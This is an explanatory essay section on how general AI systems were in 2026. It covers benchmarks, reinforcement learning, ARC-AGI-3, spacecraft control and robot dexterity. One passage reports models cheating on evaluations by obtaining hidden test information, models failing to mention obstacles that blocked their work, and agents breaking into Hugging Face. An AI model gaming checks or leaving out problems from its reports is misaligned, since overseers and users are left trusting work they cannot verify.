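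Landgrebe and Smith also convincingly answer two arguments that a machine could match human intelligence. The first is that a computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical object. This would require knowing the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody can measure. The second relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, but these theorems do not show that training will find the right network.

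However, the reply to Shwartz's demand for a theory of human thought also applies here. A machine may not need a model of the brain to match what the brain achieves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of him. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, because drugs or illness that disturb part of the brain also disturb thinking. This shows how much people depend on their brains, but another kind of machine could depend on different parts, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need.

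The lack of a guarantee is also much weaker than impossibility. People, too, learn from a past that differs from the future, and nothing guarantees that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, which they say the brain can do. But they accept that the brain is a purely physical system, and they have not shown that only living things have this ability. They also count all of inanimate nature among the systems that mathematics cannot capture. The atmosphere is one of these, yet GenCast produces useful forecasts of it. They would call GenCast a partial model, and they accept that such models exist. A partial model of what people know and do might also be good enough.

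Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the 2026 paper on flaws in the tests that companies use to show progress, but they concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis. More interestingly, they predict that machines will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long chatbot answer contains sentences that nobody has written before, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only the month after their paper. They could reply that mathematics, unlike ordinary life, has explicit rules. But their earlier example of something beyond AI models was dialogue, where the context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting, and chatbots now hold long, unscripted conversations about most subjects. A changing world is a good reason to expect a machine to make mistakes, especially a robot in an unfamiliar house, but it does not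 show that the machine can never learn to manage.

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, nearly all the famous characters would be impossible. Having a body would not make Data possible, and neither would a childhood or a culture. R2-D2 would also be impossible, since he is surely cleverer than a crow. Only machines as limited as the bronze giant Talos would still be possible. The replicants of *Blade Runner* might be an exception, because their makers engineer them from living tissue and the argument applies only to machines that run mathematical models.

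## How general are the large AI models of 2026?

The most capable AI systems at the end of 2026 are large language models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Each can draft a contract, repair software, work on a proof and operate a computer, though none was built for any one of these jobs. Their skill across these tasks is harder to judge than their breadth, because they can help settle famous problems in mathematics and still produce work that a paying client would reject.

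### How one model learns many tasks

Developers train these models in several stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Most of a large model's breadth comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of text on nearly every subject. Alignment here means training the model to follow people's instructions and refuse harmful requests.

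Much of the skill at hard problems comes from reinforcement learning. The developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model attempts the problem several times and writes out its reasoning each time. An attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. In one common method, the training program compares each reward with the average for all *n* attempts:

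advantage of attempt *i* = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) ÷ *n*

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes get an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the words of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. But if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems it can already solve occasionally.

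Some of what a model learns this way carries over to other subjects, as Li and colleagues found when training on a single problem improved a model's reasoning in several fields. The written reasoning, which researchers call a "chain of thought", matters a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* looked at what the model can do when it has to answer without one, and found that it did badly on chess puzzles and sudoku. (Most people would also struggle to do a sudoku in their heads.)

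Reinforcement learning works best when results are quick and easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. This probably explains much of the unevenness in the models' abilities.

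A finished model still only reads text and images and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program called a harness. The model writes a command, such as "open this file" or "run this test", and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is done. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so a harness for long jobs also needs a form of memory. It may replace older material with a summary or let the model keep notes in files.

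Agents of this kind can use ordinary software by looking at the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Mathematics and software

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

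Claude worked with Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One proof is also evidence of skill more than of breadth, because a program that did only mathematics could in principle have found it.

OpenAI's October run gives a better idea of what a model can do with little help. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. A mathematician with that record would be one of the most productive in history, but the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems.

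The results needed checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, by the Xena Project's count in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading the arguments.

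Software is harder to grade than a proof. Older benchmarks mostly ran tests on the AI's code and counted it as correct if it passed. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the best known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, was no longer useful (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

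*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a test from the coding-agent company Cognition, grades a code change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it. This is stricter than checking whether the code works, since maintainers turn down plenty of working code because it is hard to read, duplicates something or will cause trouble later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A model that produces an acceptable change about half the time is very useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but rather risky to use without review.

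The leading models have different strengths. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of the index but 164 on software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences between models are much smaller than the differences between kinds of work.

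### Longer tasks and paid work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs:

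chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ]

The number *h* is the "50% time horizon", because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 10 hours and 20% of those that take 160 hours.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, but people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over very different kinds of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded at one third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

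By early 2026 METR's test was nearly too easy to measure the models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is about a tenfold increase every year.

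These tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and computer security, and most have an answer that a computer can check. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did much worse. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike most of the technical tasks, these two produce results that no program can quickly judge, though neither is physical and neither seems harder than a week of expert programming.

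The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers did for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, graphic design and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI says the median project took about 11.5 hours of professional work and was worth $200.

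In a test of 240 projects, an AI agent gets the brief for each one and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges then compare it with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1%, or about 39 projects, in July 2026. Models have improved since July, so the current rate may well be higher.

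Models can do a week of programming but fail at most freelance jobs that take a day or two, partly because the work is of a different kind. A floor plan or a short animation has to look right, and models have had far less practice at that than at code. The work is also judged differently. An agent can pass METR's automatic checks with clumsy work, while a human judge looks at everything the client would notice. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when people score the work as a whole.

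Other evidence suggests that progress is broad even though ability is uneven. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI suddenly masters a few tasks at a time or gets steadily better at most of them. They drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, obtained over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, and found little sign of sudden jumps. But they chose only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their finding does not cover video editing or physical work such as plumbing.

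Even a perfect score on tests like these would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In a real job, someone first has to work out what needs doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI later tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One research group's work is a small and specialized sample, but the models included two of the strongest in the world.

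### Puzzles that no model has seen

Models might do well only on tasks that resemble their training data. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks started by the researcher François Chollet, tests this with puzzles that are easy for people but unlike anything in that data. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

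The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a program that tries every possible move scores badly even if it eventually wins.

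In spring 2026, the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often saw correctly what one action did but still misunderstood the game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a slightly different configuration, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

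Much of that improvement depended on memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The Decoder explains that the official testing harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to reason from scratch at each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material.

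ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. In the standard one, every model gets the same simple harness and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model can use its maker's memory features.

| Model | Standard setup | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
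| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of the newer standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The higher figure for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup, though the size of the gap leaves little doubt about which one was used. The first column is fairer for comparing models, but the second is closer to how people use them. The human players also kept their memory, so it seems a little unfair to test the models without theirs.

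Sceptics could still object that people learn new things from much less experience than machines do. That is no longer true in these games, at least if we count only experience gained during the game. Learning this way is still expensive. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are tidy. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. None of this holds for a kitchen or an office.

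### Learning that does not last

When a model masters a new game, its weights stay the same, and what it has worked out exists only in the text it is currently reading or in notes it has saved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built this way. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model, while running on a single graphics card.

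Notes can help a machine a great deal, but they are a limited substitute for learning. Someone who spends a year in a job picks up many small things they would never think to write down, such as which client needs a phone call or what a particular manager expects of a report. METR similarly compares its time horizons with the work of a new hire or an outside contractor who doesn't know the project. An agent without good notes would still lack that knowledge after a hundred days.

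Developers change the weights by training the model further for each new version, but this is a separate and costly process that the model doesn't carry out for itself while it works. Learning on the job is therefore the ability of fictional robots on which the models' progress is hardest to rate. Like Data, the models now learn quickly within a task, but Data also retains what he learns, such as how to dance, after the task is over.

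### Cheating and leaving things out

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check, which it can sometimes do without doing the job. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the tests that would grade it. The model cheated so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

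The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates for the two Gemini models, both made by Google, differ by a factor of nearly eight. The wide range across models suggests that making a model general does not inevitably make it cheat, and that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

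Even a rate of 0.8% is a problem for anyone who runs thousands of agents, since 10,000 runs would include about 80 with cheating. People cannot always detect the cheating from the result, because an answer that the model copied from a hidden file looks the same as one it worked out.

AI models can also fail to report problems with their work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The user then has no reason to check work that looks finished. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. But the new models did about as well as the old one on most of the company's other tests of this sort, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces.

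Some misconduct by AI agents has gone well beyond a test environment, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents needed no body for this, though films usually have robots do this kind of thing.

### Could one of these models do HAL's job?

Running a crewed spacecraft, as HAL does, is a useful test case because the job needs general intelligence but hardly any body. In the July Science News article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) compares such fictional AIs with real ones and concludes that real AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep travellers safe. According to Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, this is because AI models are excellent at working through large amounts of data but adapt poorly to unprecedented events, which are frequent in space, and one miscalculation could destroy the ship or kill the crew. On this view, AI should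 do the heavy calculation and people should make the decisions.

Tests from early 2026 support the same conclusion. *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning* (Voss, 2026) describes AstroReason-Bench, a benchmark that gave agents jobs such as scheduling contacts between satellites and ground stations. The agents did substantially worse than specialised planning software. They lost track of constraints in long plans and could not cope with the huge number of possible combinations, and over longer periods their plans became inconsistent with orbital physics.

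That result is weaker evidence against the models' generality than it seems. Human mission planners would also do worse than the specialised software, which is why they use it, and an agent can run such a program as a tool. The test also dates from January, and the best models of December scored far higher on most benchmarks than the best models available then.

Newer models have weakened one of the two objections, that AI models in general can't adapt to anything new. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with an unfamiliar situation without instructions, rose from about 8% in early July to nearly 100% in early September. But a failing life-support system is much messier than the test's puzzle games, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

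The objection about mistakes still stands. Suppose the AI has to make 300 critical decisions on a voyage and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of making none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a 95% chance, it would have to be right about 99.98% of the time. Crews can correct many mistakes, so the real requirement is less strict. But they can do this only if the AI reports what has gone wrong, and a model that sometimes fails to mention a missing file might also fail to report a faulty valve.

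Some people in the industry are more optimistic about spacecraft without crews. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues that satellite fleets are becoming too large for human operators to manage and asks whether the space industry will let AI help. These fleets are a reasonable place to start, because operators can tolerate losing one satellite among thousands. Most AI flying today is much simpler. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, gives the example of a Mars rover that picks its own laser targets with 93% accuracy.

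Keeping people in charge would be hardest on a voyage like HAL's. A radio signal takes roughly 35 to 50 minutes to travel between Earth and Jupiter, so controllers on the ground could not step in during an emergency. The crew would have to supervise the AI themselves, and it would still need supervision while they slept.

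## What can real robots do in factories, homes and streets?

HAL can do his job almost without a body, but a household robot like Andrew has to pick up wet plates, open stiff drawers and step round a sleeping dog. Factory robots have handled objects for about sixty years. Most of them repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so they fail if a part is in the wrong place. Newer robots choose their movements based on what their cameras show, and engineers train them much as they train language models.

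### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. A typical model works like this:

1. The robot's cameras take pictures. The program cuts each picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction, and usually with the current angles of the robot's joints.
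2. A large network combines all these lists. Developers usually start from a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it can link the words "green bin" to the right part of the picture without any robot training.
3. The last part of the network outputs movements, such as how far to move the hand in each direction, how much to turn it and how tightly to close it. Many models output about a second of movement at a time.
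4. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, chose movements much as a language model chooses words. Its designers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The network scores every step and is trained as the face recogniser was, with 256 steps in place of 500 employees' names. The correct step is the one that a human demonstrator took. Many newer models instead start with random movements and correct them over several rounds, until they resemble what a demonstrator would have done.

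A model that plans only a second ahead is little use for tidying a room, so developers often add a second model to direct it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version. The second model monitors the room, plans the steps, sends them one at a time to the vision-language-action model and checks whether each has worked. By July 2026 this arrangement could carry out tasks that lasted several minutes and involved hundreds of decisions.

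### Where the training data come from

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks pointed out that nobody had a similar stock of robot movements, so companies had to pay people to produce one.

The most direct way to teach a robot a task is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson's description of the usual procedure. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset or moves a second copy of the robot, which the first one imitates. The operator repeats one activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and developers train a network to mimic the recordings. Three hundred recordings of a 20-second task provide only 100 minutes of data and may teach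 the robot only that task.

Video of people is much cheaper to collect. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked up objects. Figure, another humanoid robot company, announced a similar plan to learn from first-person video. Video shows where the hands went but not how hard they pressed, so some companies give demonstrators gloves that record finger movements and sometimes force.

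Simulation is the third source. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage, and developers can vary the floor, the lighting and the weight of objects. Google uses its general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse why robots failed, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). But soft or sticky things, which are common in homes, are hard to simulate accurately.

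When developers move a model to another robot, they can reuse some of what it has learned instead of collecting examples from scratch for each new design. Parada reports that a version of Gemini Robotics 2 could adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described as the company's most capable. The company tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate are relative, so we cannot tell from them how often the robots succeeded. A rise of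 100% could be from 45% to 90%, or from 5% to 10%.

In the factory trial, Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik put Apollo 2 humanoids on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. They succeeded 96% of the time. This was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

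Without the number of trials, it is unclear how precise the success rate is. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. It is also unclear whether a "success" means one bracket or a full container.

If the 96% success rate is for placing one bracket and the container holds twenty, the robot has about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of filling it without a mistake, assuming errors are independent. For a 95% chance, it would have to place each bracket correctly about 99.7% of the time.

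This calculation assumes that the robot never corrects a mistake. If it detects every failure and retries the step once, the chance of a step failing drops to 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, because both attempts have to fail.

| Success at each step | Twenty steps, no second attempts | Twenty steps, one second attempt after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 96% | 44% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

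A robot that notices its mistakes therefore does much better than one that is only slightly more accurate. At 96% accuracy, a robot that noticed and retried half of its failures would complete about 66% of the containers. This is a good reason to have an upper model check each step. Retrying helps with objects that survive a fall, such as brackets, but not with fragile ones such as eggs.

### Driverless taxis

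A driverless taxi is also a robot, and probably the most capable one that ordinary people meet. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to several other American cities. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving, up to January 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same areas and found about 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company was judging its own cars, but such a large difference is hard to dismiss.

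These cars do only one job, and it suits a machine unusually well. A driver only has to steer, accelerate and brake. The car should touch nothing but the road, whereas housework consists almost entirely of handling objects. Unlike homes, streets also have marked lanes, signs and traffic rules, and a company can map the streets before it sends any cars. A driverless taxi thus has a capable body but narrow abilities, unlike a chatbot, which has broad abilities and no body.

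Nor do the taxis work entirely alone. Brooks points out that "self-driving" used to mean that a car needed no human control once it had a destination. It now means that nobody sits in the driver's seat, though employees elsewhere monitor the cars and occasionally send them instructions. (When he wrote, Tesla's robotaxis still had a safety employee in the front passenger seat.)

Driverless cars can depend on people more than someone watching them on an ordinary day would guess. In December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm. According to the company, so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

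### Can a language model drive a robot?

In 2026 developers found that the general-purpose models people use for writing and programming could also control robots. Until then, it had seemed obvious that a robot would need a model trained on robot data.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and people wondered whether its unusual skill at three-dimensional design would help it control a robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early experiment by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. Simonian gave the model a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and after five attempts it had painted a very good likeness. This was only an anecdote, but several companies soon ran proper tests.

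Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes. The changed scenes make this a better test of generality than the factory trial, in which the robot did one job with one type of part, but here the robot and all the objects were simulated.

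Results with real objects are lower. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials on average, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The tasks include pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach, tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and finding a marker pen hidden behind another object. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid trials.

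A robot's performance also depends on how developers connect the model to it. Before GPT-6 Astra, researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller already able to move the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports almost the opposite for GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of selecting objects when it chose a two-armed robot's movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. It succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test when it could only pick from a menu of ready-made movements. The robots and tasks differed between the two studies, and keeping a pair of arms steady is much easier than keeping a humanoid upright. Still, Toropov's results suggest that ready-made movements can limit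 a strong model.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the testing company Playground, combines the results of many robot benchmarks. On the five that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed for robots. But most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

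Controlling a robot this way is also slow and expensive. *Robot-Use Agents* explains that a language model takes time to think between commands, and the internet connection adds more delay. A glass that slips out of a robot's hand falls 45 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, so a model that needs several seconds to reply cannot catch it. Each episode in Toropov's experiments cost about $5.

These results weaken the idea that robots need special-purpose AI. The same model can draft contracts and control a robot to unfold a T-shirt, though it is far better at drafting contracts.

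### Why bodies lag behind software

The gap between contracts and T-shirts is an example of Moravec's paradox. As Ma describes the paradox in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, reasoning needs relatively little computing power, while basic sensing and movement need a great deal. Moravec's explanation was that sensing and movement evolved much earlier than reasoning.

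That explains why people underestimate the difficulty of clearing a table, but it explains less well which tasks are hard for machines. Sight and hearing are also very old, yet computers learned to label photographs and transcribe speech years before robots could fold laundry. The availability of data explains this order better. By the time neural networks could learn from photographs, recordings and documents, people had stored enormous numbers of them, but almost no data about what their fingers felt.

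Robots can collect their own data, but only in real time. XDOF runs six stations in parallel and can complete 480 trials a day. At that rate, a million trials would take nearly six years. A model learning to program can make a million attempts far faster, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and nothing needs tidying up afterwards.

Hands also wear out. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong enough and last long enough for industrial work. Most robot hands are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. A hand that grips something every ten seconds closes 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, or about 720,000 times in a working year. The Apollo 2 hand has five fingers and 22 independent movements, so it has many more parts that can fail than a simple gripper. The trials at Mercedes-Benz were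 too short to show how long it would last.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can discard a bad change and run the tests again, but a robot that drops a bowl leaves a hazard on the floor, and one that pulls too hard on a drawer may damage itself. Developers therefore must be much more cautious about letting robots learn by trial and error where people would use them.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

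Brooks thinks that the leading humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human manual workers within decades. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers gave it data in a suitable form. They had already worked out how to record these things so that people far away, or in the future, could hear, see or read them.
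2. No comparable technology exists for touch. Nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Video contains no touch, so a robot cannot learn human dexterity from video alone.

His evidence for the third step is strong. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

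But she did light the match. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that she had always relied on her fingertips and had no time to practise without them. A machine that had never had touch might learn to use other signals, such as the way an object shifts when a finger pushes it. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's. Nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the right one.

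The best reply to Brooks comes from Holson, whose criticism of robot training Brooks had quoted with approval. Holson had proposed a set of tasks that any eight-year-old could do, including some that he thought robots could not do without a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. When he visited the company Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter without sensing force. The developers had used more demonstrations instead.

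This is a serious problem for the third and fourth steps of Brooks's argument, at least for some tasks. It does not quite refute his criticism of Tesla and Figure, because he was criticising the plan to learn from videos of human hands, and Physical Intelligence's robots learned from people who controlled them remotely. Remote-control demonstrations record the robot's own movements, so nobody has to work out how a human finger's movement would translate to a gripper. The robots also learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations of it, which is a long way from being able to pick up any new skill.

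Brooks might still be right about tasks where the hand blocks the view of what it is doing, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag, since more cameras would not help much. He may also be right that robots need to learn plans as well as reactions. Most robot learning maps current sensor readings to the robot's next action, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. One attempt to fill this gap puts a planning model above the movement model, but it plans whole steps like "pick up the can" rather than the fine adjustments Brooks had in mind.

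His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. He also has decades of experience building them, and his warning about durability does not depend on how quickly the software improves.

### Working near people

A robot that cooks dinner or helps someone out of bed has to work within reach of people. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it walks, and he says manufacturers' videos rarely show anyone closer.

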